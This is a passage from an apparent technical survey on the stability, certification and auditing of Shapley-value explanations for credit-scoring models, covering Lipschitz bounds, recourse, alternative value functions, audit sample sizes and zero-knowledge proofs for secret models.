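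They also trained neural networks with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty on large weights that tends to reduce L. On a wine dataset and three image datasets, stronger weight decay made the Shapley values change less under random perturbations. Accuracy barely changed on three datasets but fell on the fourth when the penalty was large. A lender could use weight decay to make explanations more stable, but the experiment doesn't guarantee stability, because random perturbations may miss the direction that changes the explanation most.

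### Why the certificate is often weak

To use the bound, the lender has to know the Lipschitz constant L. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes this constant as often intractable to compute and difficult to approximate. For a neural network, an upper limit on L can be computed quickly by multiplying together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a distance.

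For the small network 40I + 20D + 20·max(0, I + D − 1), these factors are about 1.7 and 49, which gives a limit of 85, while the true L is 72. The product is too high because the direction the first layer stretches most is not the one the second layer is most sensitive to. Each further layer can increase the overestimate.

Even the exact L may be much too large for a given applicant, because the steepest region determines it, even if that region is far from that applicant. Lin and colleagues call their bounds conservative for this reason and suggest looking for tighter ones that cover only perturbations of a specific size. Bound propagation seems suited to finding such bounds, although Boetius and colleagues use it in VeriSHAP only for one fixed input at a time.

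Tree models have no finite L unless they are constant, because the output can jump when a feature crosses a threshold. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) computes intervals for the SHAP values of trees, but the intervals reflect the effect of adding a few unlabelled training examples to the leaves while the input stays fixed.

Inputs that follow the same branch of a single tree can get different SHAP values, although *Combination of Weak Learners eXplanations to Improve Random Forest eXplicability Robustness* (2024) claims that they always get the same ones. Suppose a tree gives 80 points for high income without checking debt. If income is low, it gives 20 points for low debt and 0 for high debt. The reference applicant has low income and high debt. All applicants with high income follow the same branch, but the SHAP values are 80 for income and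 0 for debt if the applicant has high debt, and 70 for income and 10 for debt if the applicant has low debt.

Two applicants with high income both score 80 through the same branch. The one with low debt gets Shapley values of 70 for income and 10 for debt, while the one with high debt gets 80 and 0. Their explanations differ because both applicants follow the other branch in the coalition where only debt is known.

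Baseline and marginal Shapley values don't change if no feature crosses any threshold used anywhere in the tree or ensemble, because every combined input still reaches the same leaves. For example, if the income thresholds nearest to an applicant's €35,000 are €34,000 and €36,500, correcting the income to €35,200 doesn't change the Shapley values.

A large ensemble may have so many thresholds that this range is tiny. If only income is uncertain, the lender can still compute one exact explanation for each interval between thresholds and report the lowest and highest values. This gives exact limits without a Lipschitz constant.

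### Probabilistic and smoothed guarantees

Another approach allows the model to be steep in some places. In *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022) assume only that most pairs of nearby inputs satisfy the Lipschitz condition. They prove that the SHAP values of most nearby pairs then differ by at most 2√n·L times the distance between the inputs. This bound does apply to Shapley values, specifically the baseline version that sets unknown features to zero.

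However, the failure rate can be higher for explanations than for the model's outputs. A model can be smooth between real applicants but jump between inputs whose income has been set to zero. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption must cover such masked inputs, and the two failure rates agree only under a further condition on how often masked inputs occur. In their experiments, they used the model's failure rate on data pairs to predict the stability of the explanations.

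In all 28 combinations of dataset and model, SHAP was more stable than predicted, often by a wide margin. But these tests counted two inputs as nearby if their distance was at most the median for the training data, a threshold that includes about half of all pairs. Such a guarantee also provides little assurance about any one applicant, who may be among the minority of cases where it fails.

Smoothing makes a model less steep by averaging its outputs over many noisy copies of the input. If scores run from 0 to 80 and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ on each feature, the smoothed model has a Lipschitz constant of at most 80/(σ√(2π)), or about 32/σ. This holds even for a tree model, so the lender can apply the earlier bound.

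But the certificate then covers the Shapley values of the smoothed model, and the lender would have to use that model to score applicants. With σ = 1, the noise is as large as the usual variation between applicants, yet a shift of 0.1 could still change each value by up to 6.4 points. Jin and colleagues point out that stronger smoothing usually gives stronger guarantees but lowers accuracy.

One method avoids smoothing by certifying how often the model's decision stays the same when more features are revealed. It starts from a set of important features, such as the three with the highest Shapley values, and masks the rest. Each trial then reveals up to r of the masked features at random and checks whether the decision changes. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 trials are enough to estimate how often the decision stays the same to within 5 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence.

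If the decision stays the same in all 59 trials, the lender can state with the same confidence that at most 5 percent of such additions would change it. Jin and colleagues call this certifying "hard stability", although it doesn't rule out every failure. Because the guarantee applies to any model and any attribution method, it doesn't show that the Shapley values are accurate, or that they would stay similar if the applicant's income changed.

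Several other recent guarantees also cover something other than the Shapley values of the original model:

- *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) treats an attribution map as a division of the image into regions. It certifies that each pixel of a smoothed map keeps its label when the image changes by less than a given distance.
- Wang and Jia (2026), in *EnsembleSHAP*, certify their own attribution method for ensembles whose members see random subsets of the features. They argue that standard Shapley values lack a security guarantee in this setting.
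- *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) proves a lower bound on an overall stability index under Gaussian noise. The bound falls linearly as the noise increases and eventually reaches zero.
- Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, measure the average change in an explanation under small random changes. Their stability bound assumes that the explanation is locally Lipschitz, which is what a certificate for Shapley values would have to prove.

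### Robustness against recourse

Rejected applicants may want recourse, meaning advice on what to change to get a better result. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that providing recourse can conflict with robustness. The paper treats an attribution as a direction, so a positive value means the applicant should raise the feature and a negative value means they should lower it.

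An attribution method is recourse sensitive if it points towards a sufficient improvement whenever one is within the applicant's reach. It can point towards any such improvement, and the size of the attribution doesn't matter. If no sufficient improvement is within reach, the method can return anything. Robustness here requires only continuity, meaning that the attribution never jumps as the input changes, which is a weaker condition than a Lipschitz bound.

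Under mild conditions, the theorem covers any measure of benefit that depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change. For each such measure, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and continuous.

A model with one feature shows why. Suppose the score is x², and an applicant wants to gain at least 1 point but can change x by at most 2. Increasing x by 2 adds 4x + 4 points, which is enough if x is at least −0.75. Decreasing x by 2 adds 4 − 4x points, which is enough if x is at most 0.75.

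The attribution must be negative below −0.75, where only moving left gains enough, and positive above 0.75, where only moving right does. A continuous attribution must therefore equal zero somewhere between these two points. An attribution of zero gives no direction, even though everyone there can gain enough by moving either way.

With a reference of 0, the baseline Shapley value in this example is x². At x = −1 it is 1, which would be read as advice to move right, but moving right by 2 or less does not raise the applicant's score. More generally, baseline and marginal Shapley values are continuous for any model with a finite L, so these values fail to provide recourse when the two goals conflict. As in Kumar and co-authors' one-feature model, the sign of a value does not show which way to move.

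Fokkema and colleagues also tested SHAP on a model that accepts profile pictures if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. For one rejected picture, SHAP gave all the pixels nearly the same small negative value, but darkening them all equally would not increase the contrast.

They argue that recourse should take priority when the purpose is to help people change a decision. A counterfactual explanation gives the nearest input with the desired result, so it always provides recourse if that input is within reach. But the explanation can change abruptly where several such inputs are equally near. If a model rejects everyone inside a circle, two almost identical applicants on either side of its centre get opposite advice. Points like this centre may be rare, but each affects everyone close to it.

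Robustness and recourse are compatible for some models. If an applicant can change every feature and the accepted inputs form a convex set (any mixture of two accepted inputs is also accepted), an explanation that points to the nearest accepted input satisfies both. The inputs that pass a linear scorecard form such a set. For models with one feature, Fokkema and colleagues show exactly when the two properties are compatible. Leaving aside people whose result is already good enough, it must be possible to divide those who have a way to improve into a group told to lower the feature and a group told to raise it, with a gap between the groups.

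They also suggest changing what the explanation describes. It could use a transformed feature. In the example, the score is linear in x², so the advice could be to increase x². That advice never jumps, but it leaves the applicant to work out how to follow it. The explanation could also report every direction that works. People between −0.75 and 0.75 would then see both directions, so the explanation wouldn't have to switch between them at a single point.

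### When the model itself changes sharply

Sometimes an explanation should change abruptly. *ExSum* (2022) gives the example of a decision tree that splits on a feature at 3. Inputs with values of 2.99 and 3.01 go to different subtrees, which may use entirely different features, so faithful explanations for the two inputs can differ completely.

Efficiency forces at least one Shapley value to change when the model's output jumps. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) defines SHAP values as locally stable if each one stays within a stated tolerance of its original value throughout a given region around the input. The model's output can then change by at most the sum of the tolerances within that region. If a lender's three-feature model adds 40 points once income reaches €30,000, two otherwise identical applicants earning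 €29,990 and €30,010 must differ by more than 13 points on at least one Shapley value.

Shapley values can also change for good reason when the score doesn't. In the tree that gives 80 points for high income, the two applicants score the same, but the first would have earned 20 points for low debt if their income had been low. Giving both applicants the same explanation would hide this difference.

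The case for robustness is that people tend to apply an explanation to inputs other than the one it was computed for. For a heart-disease model, Günther and colleagues compared a patient with the 50 nearest neighbours in the data. Even among neighbours of nearly the same age, the SHAP value of age was positive for some and negative for others. A doctor who saw only one of these values could easily draw the wrong conclusion about similar patients. *ExSum* also acknowledges that erratic models are harder to understand, because their behaviour has fewer patterns that generalize.

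Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP values are informative about the model if they come with a region of positive probability and small enough tolerances. They propose publishing the SHAP values of people with similar inputs along with the explanation. Checking fifty such neighbours can reveal that the values are unstable in the region, but cannot prove that they are stable throughout it. For the applicant with €29,990, the lender could also report the threshold at €30,000, which would be more useful than forcing the explanations on either side to agree.

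## Finding the model changes an explanation cannot detect

Suppose a lender replaces its model, and an auditor scores every real applicant with both the old and the new version. Even if all the scores match, the two models' marginal Shapley values can differ, and recent releases of TreeSHAP use the marginal version by default, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026).

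Conditional Shapley values cannot detect a switch from the credit model f = 40I + 20D + 20ID to g = 40P + 20D + 20PD, which gives every real applicant the same score. For the applicant who scores 80, the conditional values of income and postcode are both 13.3 under either model. Marginal Shapley values do detect the switch, since income's value falls from 27.5 to 0 and postcode's rises from 0 to 27.5.

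The marginal values differ because f and g disagree on combinations that no applicant has, such as high income with postcode 0. As a result, v(I) is 60 under f and 35 under g. The conditional version averages only over real applicants, so these disagreements don't affect it.

### How much the real scores leave open

There are infinitely many other models that match f on every real applicant. Four combinations of the three features never occur. Write a₀ and a₁ for a model's scores on high income with postcode 0, where the subscript is the value of D. Write b₀ and b₁ for its scores on low income with postcode 1. Income's marginal value for our applicant is then

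15 + a₀/12 + a₁/6 − b₀/24 − 5b₁/24

Under f, the four scores are 40, 80, 0 and 20, which gives 27.5. Under g, they are 0, 20, 40 and 80, which gives 0. If all scores have to stay between 0 and 80, the values for income and postcode can each be anything from −5 to 35, and debt's can be anything from 8.3 to 21.7. Without a limit on the scores, any three values that add up to 45 are possible.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves a similar result for data spread evenly along the diagonal of a square, so that two continuous features are always equal. One can keep a model's outputs on the diagonal and change its outputs elsewhere to produce a particular SHAP explanation. Several groups have shown experimentally that such changes can hide a model's use of a sensitive feature from SHAP.

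An auditor can report the range of possible values, rather than a single value, as a certificate. If there are too many combinations to list, the auditor can use a cruder limit from Lin and colleagues. Suppose two models agree on all realistic inputs and their outputs lie between −B and B. If a share Q of the combined inputs for coalition S is realistic, then v(S) differs between the models by at most 2B(1 − Q). Subtracting 40 from every credit score gives B = 40. Half of the combinations for v(I) are realistic, so the limit is 40 points, and the actual difference is 25.

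### Features that are almost copies

If two features are almost copies, most combinations of their values are possible but some are very rare. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), at the US lender Discover Financial Services, study this case in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*. They measure the difference between two models by the root mean square difference between their scores over real inputs.

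In one of their examples, x₁ and x₂ measure the same quantity. Suppose the quantity has a standard deviation of 1 and each measurement has a typical error of 0.01. Adding 10(x₁ − x₂) to a model typically moves a real score by only 0.14 points, because the two measurements nearly cancel. But if both measurements average zero, it adds 10x₁ to the marginal Shapley value of x₁ and subtracts 10x₂ from that of x₂, so each value typically moves by 10 points. As the errors shrink toward zero, the ratio between the changes in marginal values and real scores grows without limit, so no fixed multiple of the change in real scores can bound the change in marginal values.

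For conditional values, Miroshnikov and colleagues prove a bound on how much the explanations of two models can differ. If each applicant's Shapley values are treated as one list, the root mean square distance between the two models' lists, taken over all applicants, is at most the root mean square difference in scores, which is 0.14 here. This bound would help a lender whose retrained models score applicants alike but rely on different correlated features.

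They also give a condition that guarantees marginal values are unique, meaning that two models that agree on real data have the same marginal values. The condition is that every set of combinations with positive probability under the marginal version also has positive probability in the data. The two measurements meet this condition if their errors are normally distributed, so marginal values can be unique and still unstable.

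### Why two theorems on conditional values seem to conflict

Lin and colleagues prove that conditional values are robust to model changes, while *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (Yeh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) proves that they are not. Both theorems are correct, and they are compatible because they measure the change in the model differently.

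Lin and colleagues bound the change in Shapley values using the largest difference between the two models' outputs. If that difference is e, each v(S) changes by at most e, so each Shapley value changes by at most 2e and the whole list of n values by at most 2√n·e. For the baseline and marginal versions, e has to cover every input, but for the conditional version it only has to cover inputs that can occur. Models f and g differ by up to 60 points on impossible inputs and by 0 on real ones, so the theorem limits the change in each marginal value to 120 points and the change in each conditional value to 0.

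Yeh and colleagues multiply the difference at each input x by p(x), the probability density of the data there. They call a value function strongly T-robust if the following holds for any two models and any distribution: whenever

|f₁(x) − f₂(x)| · p(x) ≤ e for every x,

no v(S) changes by more than T·e. Rare inputs therefore count for little, and the model may change a great deal on them.

The marginal and baseline versions fail this definition on the credit data. Because f and g disagree only where p is 0, their weighted difference is 0 everywhere, so e = 0 and no v(S) should change. But v(I) changes by 25 points in the marginal version and by 40 in the baseline version with the all-zeros reference.

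To show that the conditional version fails too, Yeh and colleagues need an input that is rare but possible. They take two independent, normally distributed features and a model that returns the first. The input has the value 0 for the first feature and an extreme value t for the second. The altered model adds C to the output whenever the second feature equals t. This raises v for the second feature from 0 to C under both the baseline and conditional versions. We can make the density at such inputs as small as we like by choosing a more extreme t, so no finite T is large enough.

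The same thing can happen in lending. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 has a certain combination of features, and a new model scores that combination 50 points higher. The weighted difference is 0.05. When all features are known, v is the applicant's score, so it rises by 50 and T would have to be at least 1,000. Any value function that equals the applicant's score when all features are known fails in this way if it has to explain rare applicants. An explanation should change when the score it explains changes by 50 points, so this failure is hardly a defect.

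On the original credit data, the conditional version satisfies the inequality with T = 4, because each real combination makes up a quarter of the applicants. The theorem of Yeh and colleagues shows only that no single T works for all distributions.

### Value functions that leave out unrealistic inputs

Yeh and colleagues propose a value function called Joint Baseline Shapley, or JBshap. It fills in the unknown features from a reference input, as the baseline version does, and then multiplies the model's score on the combined input by the density there:

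v(S) = f(z) · p(z), where z is the combined input

If the weighted difference between two models is at most e everywhere, v(S) cannot change by more than e, so JBshap is strongly T-robust with T = 1. It is also provably the only value function that satisfies this definition and six other conditions. Three of those conditions imply that v(S) depends only on the score and the density at z. Linearity then makes v(S) proportional to their product, and an efficiency condition fixes the constant at 1.

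This linearity condition applies to the data distribution as well as the model. If a lender merges two groups of customers, v(S) for the merged group must be the weighted average of the two groups' values. There is no obvious reason for an explanation of a credit score to have this property, and conditional averages generally don't.

For the credit applicant, JBshap gives income 7.5, debt 5 and postcode 7.5 under both f and g. These add up to 20 instead of 80 because JBshap multiplies the score by the share of the data with this applicant's features, which is a quarter. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, object that JBshap explains the product of score and density, which can behave quite differently from the score. In their example, the model returns exp(x₁²/2), where x₁ and x₂ are independent and normally distributed. Multiplying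 by the density cancels x₁, so a version of JBshap that averages over many references gave all the credit to x₂, which the model ignores, at each of 500 test points.

Their own proposal, ManifoldShap, keeps the score but restricts the inputs to a region Z of realistic ones, which someone must choose first. In its simplest form, it combines known and unknown features as the marginal version does, discards any combination outside Z, and averages the scores of the rest.

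Taufiq and colleagues add a second definition of robustness, under which no v(S) may change by more than T·e between two models that differ by at most e within a chosen region, however much they differ outside it. ManifoldShap satisfies this with T = 1 on Z, since it averages scores from Z only. It also satisfies the definition of Yeh and colleagues if Z is the set of inputs with density above some cut-off c. In that case T = 1/c, because models whose density-weighted difference is at most e differ by at most e/c within Z.

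The table gives the largest possible change in any v(S) when the difference between two models, measured as in the left column, is e.

| Measure of the difference | Marginal | Conditional | ManifoldShap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest difference on inputs that can occur | No limit | e | e |
| Largest difference times density | No limit | No general limit | e/c |
| Largest difference within Z | No limit | No general limit | e |

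The conditional version has no general limit in the last row because Z may leave out some real applicants. If the model raises those applicants' scores by K, the average score v(none) rises by K times their share of the data, and K can be arbitrarily large. The problem is smaller for a lender whose scores have a fixed range. If scores run from 0 to 80 and 1 percent of applicants are outside Z, v(none) can change by at most 0.8 points, although v may change more for coalitions with unusual known values.

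Part of ManifoldShap's robustness comes from being defined only for applicants inside Z, which leaves anyone outside Z without an explanation. This avoids the one-in-1,000 problem if that applicant falls outside Z, but the lender still owes a rejected applicant an explanation.

Taufiq and colleagues compared the methods on a model that takes two features, correlated at 0.85, and returns the first. The unused second feature had the larger Shapley value at none of 500 test points under the marginal version, 4 percent under ManifoldShap and more than 30 percent under the conditional version. The researchers then changed the model outside a region containing 99.9 percent of the data. After this change, the second feature had the larger Shapley value at more than half of the points under the marginal version and about 10 percent under ManifoldShap.

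They also tested models on two crime-related datasets, COMPAS and Communities and Crime. For inputs within Z, the models used only race, or a community's racial makeup. Under ManifoldShap, this feature ranked first for most records, and the synthetic columns they had added ranked first for none. Under the marginal and conditional versions, a synthetic column ranked first more often than the feature the models used. These tests favour ManifoldShap because it used the same region that determined where the model changed, which an auditor would not know.

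### What these value functions give up

If two features are copies, no method can ignore changes on unrealistic inputs, give 0 to unused features and also satisfy efficiency. For example, the models 40I and 40P agree on all real applicants, so a method that ignores changes on unrealistic inputs must explain both in the same way. Income has to get 0 because the second model doesn't use it, and postcode has to get 0 because the first doesn't. Debt also gets 0 because neither model uses it. But an applicant with high income scores 20 points above average, so efficiency requires the values to add up to 20.

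The marginal version can give the two models different attributions, and the conditional version can give unused features nonzero attributions. ManifoldShap gives unused features 0 if Z limits each feature separately. In the credit data, Z requires income and postcode to be equal, so ManifoldShap gives the same 13.3, 18.3 and 13.3 as the conditional version. Taufiq and colleagues defend this kind of result by arguing that a model that uses the feature is indistinguishable on realistic inputs from one that doesn't. That is reasonable for someone who sees only the scores, but the lender can check which column its program reads. In *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, Rozenfeld (2024) goes further and calls the conditional approach fundamentally unsound from a causal perspective.

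Value functions confined to realistic inputs also change when the data changes. Suppose the lender keeps f, but the link between income and postcode weakens. Half of all applicants still have high income, half have low debt and half have postcode 1. The table shows postcode's value for the same applicant. Here, ManifoldShap leaves out any combination of the three features that fewer than 3 percent of applicants have.

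| Applicants whose postcode equals income | Marginal | Conditional | ManifoldShap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| 90% | 0 | 10.7 | 13.3 |
| 80% | 0 | 8.0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The conditional value falls gradually, even though neither the model nor the applicant has changed. ManifoldShap's value drops from 13.3 to 0 when the mismatched combinations become common enough to count as realistic. With 90 percent matching, lowering the cut-off from 3 to 2 percent has the same effect. A certificate therefore has to include the cut-off and, preferably, how the values change with it.

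Taufiq and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between robustness and causal accuracy. A larger Z brings ManifoldShap closer to the marginal version, and a smaller Z makes it more robust. In one of their experiments, excluding 20 percent of the data moved an unused feature's values away from 0.

### Which assumptions an auditor can check

These theorems all compare two models on the same data distribution, so they don't cover a change of background sample. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) lists such a change among the reasons that SHAP explanations vary. An auditor with access to the lender's full records can draw a new sample and recompute the values. Without that access, the auditor has to trust the background sample or verify it some other way.

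Testing two models on real data can partly show whether they agree. The theorem by Lin and colleagues depends on the largest difference between the models over all inputs that can occur, which no test sample can establish. But suppose the models give identical scores to 1,000 randomly chosen applicants. Then, with 95 percent confidence, they disagree on at most 0.3 percent of all applicants. If scores range from 0 to 80, the root mean square difference is then at most 4.4 points. The theorem by Miroshnikov and colleagues uses this to limit the root mean square change in applicants' lists of conditional values. This limit applies to the average, so an applicant among the 0.3 percent could still get a completely different explanation.

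The conditional distribution is harder to check because the lender has to estimate it. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* reports that two software packages for conditional Shapley importances, shapr and xplainfi, provide no confidence intervals with established coverage. Sengupta and colleagues add that conditional values may not vary continuously with the model if the estimator is unstable.

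A common approach is to train a second model, called a surrogate, to predict the first model's output from any subset of the features. A low prediction error doesn't show that the surrogate is right. On census data, Yeh and colleagues compared two surrogates with validation errors of 0.0278 and 0.0277. The Shapley value for sex computed from one was less than half the value computed from the other.

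Sparse data causes errors even if everyone is honest. Yeh and colleagues also considered the model 10x₁ − 10x₂ and a record whose three independent features have values of 3, −3 and 10. The model doesn't use the third feature, but few records have a value near 10, so the estimated average for similar records depends mostly on the record itself. With about 1,000 data points, conditional estimates still gave the third feature more credit than the other two received on average. When they sampled from an estimated distribution, the third feature's credit approached 0 only after the dataset exceeded 10,000 points.

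ManifoldShap depends less on the accuracy of the density estimate, because it uses the density only to decide whether an input is in Z. In a test with 50 highly correlated features, Taufiq and colleagues found that it ranked the right feature first at about 80 percent of the points, whether they used a poor density estimate or the exact density. This is encouraging, but the test used only one simulated dataset. Densities are generally hard to estimate in many dimensions. The error rate they give for kernel density estimation, a standard method, implies that a lender with 20 features needs 64 times as many records to halve the mean squared error.

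An auditor can test whether Z covers enough real applicants. If 990 of 1,000 new applicants fall inside it, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that it covers at least 95 percent of the population. But a region containing every possible input would also pass, and it would reduce ManifoldShap to the marginal version. So the auditor also has to check that Z excludes unrealistic combinations. Some are logically impossible, such as an applicant who has been employed longer than they have been alive. Others are only missing from the data, and the lender has to decide whether those are impossible or just rare. The certificate should record that decision.

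## Verifying an explanation from an untrusted provider

The checks so far assume that the lender reports what its software computed, but it may have reasons not to. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer et al., 2025) describes a bank that refuses a loan and would rather give an explanation nobody can contest than one that could serve as evidence of discrimination. If the model is secret, the bank can explain a different model from the one it uses, switch models for certain applicants, or change the model after an audit. It can also adjust the settings of the explanation software until the result looks harmless. An auditor's ability to detect these manipulations depends on its access to the model.

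### Predictions and explanations only

Applicants who pool their scores and explanations can use efficiency as one test. Each applicant's values must add up to their score minus the average score. The applicants may not know the average, but it is the same for all of them, so the difference between two applicants' sums must equal the difference between their scores. In the credit model, the applicant with high income and low debt scores 80, and their values add up to 45. An applicant with high income and high debt scores 40, and their values add up to 5. The scores differ by 40, and so do the sums.

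This test can expose a lender that explains a model with different scores, or that uses background data with a different average for some applicants, but not one that swaps the values of two features. For the first applicant, invented values of 17.5 for income, 27.5 for debt and 0 for postcode add up to 45, just like the true values of 27.5, 17.5 and 0. With 20 features, the lender can invent 19 values and choose the last one to make the total right. Pooling more explanations doesn't help, because the lender can do this for every applicant.

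Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, propose another test, which is that people with the same explanation should get the same prediction. They call this consistency, which is unrelated to the axiom of that name. They measure it as the probability that a random person and a second person with the same explanation get the same prediction.

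SHAP has a perfect consistency of 1 because of efficiency. Identical lists of values have identical sums, so the predictions must be identical too. But the invented values also pass, because they satisfy efficiency as well. If the applicants have exact values, this test adds nothing to the efficiency check.

The check could be more useful when the lender reports only a ranking or the signs of the values, but then an honest lender can fail it. In the credit model, income has the largest absolute value for all four types of applicant, debt the second largest and postcode the smallest. All four types therefore get the same ranking, although their scores are 0, 20, 40 and 80.

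Consistency is also hard to estimate, because the auditor needs to see the same explanation at least twice. The estimator that Dasgupta and co-authors use counts an explanation that occurs only once as a failure. On six datasets, it put SHAP's consistency between 0 and 0.03, although the true figure is 1, because hardly any two records had exactly the same explanation. Reducing each explanation to the signs of its top five features raised the estimates to between 0.35 and 0.89.

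Dasgupta and colleagues prove that the mean squared error of the estimated consistency is at most e if the number of records is at least the number of possible explanations times (12/e) · ln(3/e). For 2,048 explanations and e = 0.01, this is about 14 million records. The bound is very loose. In an experiment with a decision tree with 2,048 leaves, each serving as an explanation, 4,300 records were enough for an estimate of 0.9 when the true value was 1. If every explanation is unique, however, no number of records is enough. They construct two explanation methods that give the same explanations on any finite sample, even though one has a consistency of 1 and the other 0.5.

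### How many explanations an audit needs

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, study explanations that make a claim about other people. Each explanation of a model's yes-or-no decision gives a region around the applicant and a simple rule that should match the model inside that region. For example, a lender might tell an applicant that it refuses people with an income below €20,000 and debts above €10,000. The auditor sees a random sample of applicants with their decisions and explanations, but cannot choose inputs to test.

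Three definitions describe the audit:

- The local loss of an explanation is the share of people in its region for whom the rule and the model disagree.
- The explainability loss is the share of all applicants whose explanation has a local loss of at least γ, a threshold that the auditor chooses.
- The locality, λ, is the share of the population inside an explanation's region, taken for the explanation where this share is smallest.

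The auditor tries to estimate the explainability loss to within ε₂. Since it cannot measure each local loss exactly, the definition of success also allows the threshold γ to shift by a fraction ε₁ in either direction.

One method is to split the sample in two and test the explanations from the first half on the people in the second half. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of applicants this requires is

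1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

The second term is usually much larger. Measuring a local loss near γ to within γε₁ requires around 1/(γε₁)² applicants inside the region, and only a share λ of random applicants fall inside it. If every region covers at least 10 percent of the population, and γ, ε₁ and ε₂ are all 0.1, the formula gives about 100,000 applicants.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also prove a lower bound. It requires tolerances below 1/48, a threshold γ below 1/3, a locality below ε₂², and a mild condition on the data that any distribution with a density satisfies. For every auditing method, there is then a model and a way of explaining it that defeat the method with probability at least 1/3 if the auditor sees no more than

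1 / (2592 · λ^(1 − 8ε))

applicants, where ε is the larger of the two tolerances. The regions in this construction are boxes, meaning that they set a range for each feature, and the rule in each box always gives the same answer.

The proof uses a randomly chosen model whose explainability loss is close to either 1/2 or 1/2 + 4ε₂, with the same explanations in both cases. If too few people fall into a region, their decisions contain no information about which case holds. For at least 5/6 of samples of the stated size, each case still has a probability of at least 2/5. No single estimate is close enough to both values, so the auditor is wrong with probability at least 5/6 · 2/5 = 1/3.

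Small regions are hard to avoid when there are many features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg take data spread over three concentric spheres in d dimensions, with a model that labels points on the inner and outer spheres positive and points on the middle one negative. They explain a point on the outer sphere with a linear rule that applies inside a ball around it. A flat boundary cannot separate the curved parts of the spheres inside a large ball, but shrinking the ball leaves very little data in it. They prove that either the rule is wrong for at least a sixth of the data in the ball, or the ball contains at most 1/3ᵈ⁻¹ of all the data.

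With 20 features, this share is less than one in a billion, so the auditor would expect to draw more than a billion records before finding one in the ball. For box explanations with the same locality and tolerances of 0.01, the lower bound is about 84,000 applicants with 20 features and 2 billion with 30. These two figures don't apply to balls, because they come from a theorem about constant rules in boxes, and the theorem for balls is about linear rules.

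A lender's data may be easier to audit than the lower bound implies. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that Anchors, a method that explains decisions with box-shaped regions of the feature space, can give auditable explanations for tables with few features. The lower bound is also a worst-case result, since it shows only that each auditor fails on some model. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg still conclude that users without access to the model can never guarantee that it is trustworthy. Even a successful audit would establish only that the rules match the decisions, and the explanations could still mislead in other ways.

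### What a bound for Shapley values would need

The query bounds do not apply directly to SHAP. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg state that Shapley methods fall outside their definition because it is unclear what region or rule a list of Shapley values corresponds to. If the lender reports 27.5 points for income, nothing follows about how it will decide other applications, so those decisions cannot contradict the explanation.

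A Shapley version would first need a different definition of loss. One option is the share of applicants for whom at least one reported Shapley value is more than γ points from the true value. Whether an auditor could estimate this share from real applicants would depend on the value function. With the marginal value function, even an unlimited sample may not be enough, as the comparison of models f and g showed.

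With the conditional version, real applicants do determine the values, so a finite bound is possible in principle. To estimate v(S) directly, the auditor needs people who match the applicant on every feature in S. With 20 independent yes-or-no features, each split evenly, only one person in 524,288 matches on a given set of 19. The share of matching people would probably play the role of locality, although a method that pools information across coalitions might need fewer records.

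The explanation could also include a region and a tolerance for each value, as Günther and colleagues propose. An auditor could then look for people in the region whose scores differ from the applicant's by more than the sum of the tolerances. The number of records needed would again depend on how many people the region contains. But the swapped values for income and debt could still pass, because this check compares only the scores.

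### Choosing the inputs

An auditor that can submit its own inputs can recompute the Shapley values without inferring anything from other people's explanations. Eight queries cover every possible input to the credit model, so the auditor can calculate the exact values for any applicant and any background data, and will find that income and debt have been swapped.

Larger models require sampling. For the lender's 20-feature model with scores from 0 to 80, the Hoeffding bound for permutation sampling shows that about 72,000 model calls are enough to estimate every value within 5 points with 95 percent confidence. This is roughly the accuracy needed to detect a swap of two values that are 10 points apart. The auditor should check the reported values using the lender's stated background data, then repeat the calculation with its own to see how much the ranking depends on the choice of background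 data.

However, the lender may answer these queries with a different model from the one that scores applicants. The lender can easily recognise many of the combined inputs, such as high income with postcode 0 in the credit data. The auditor can resubmit past applicants and compare the answers with their recorded scores, but this doesn't detect a model that differs only on off-data inputs.

An auditor with the full model can also compute proven bounds with VeriSHAP, which can take about as long as a careful sampling estimate. Boetius and colleagues ran KernelSHAP 100 times, using the largest samples that fitted in memory, to measure how much its results varied. On the credit card default data, these runs took 123 seconds, compared with 133 seconds for exact values.

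### Proofs about a secret model

Lenders may refuse to hand over a model they consider a trade secret. Yadav and colleagues address this with two cryptographic tools, a commitment and a zero-knowledge proof. The lender publishes the commitment, a short string that fixes the model's weights without revealing them, and cannot later find different weights that match it. The zero-knowledge proof then lets the applicant verify that the lender ran a stated computation on the committed weights, and reveals nothing else about them.

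ExpProof applies these tools to LIME, an explanation method that samples points near the applicant, scores them with the model and fits a linear approximation. The coefficients of this approximation are the explanation. The lender commits to the weights once, and the network's architecture is public. For each applicant, the procedure is as follows:

1. The applicant sends a random number, which the software combines with one that the lender committed to earlier. The result determines the sampled points, so neither side can steer them.
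2. The lender computes the prediction and the explanation.
3. The lender proves that it sampled the right points, scored them with the committed model and fitted the approximation correctly.
4. The applicant checks the proof without seeing the weights.

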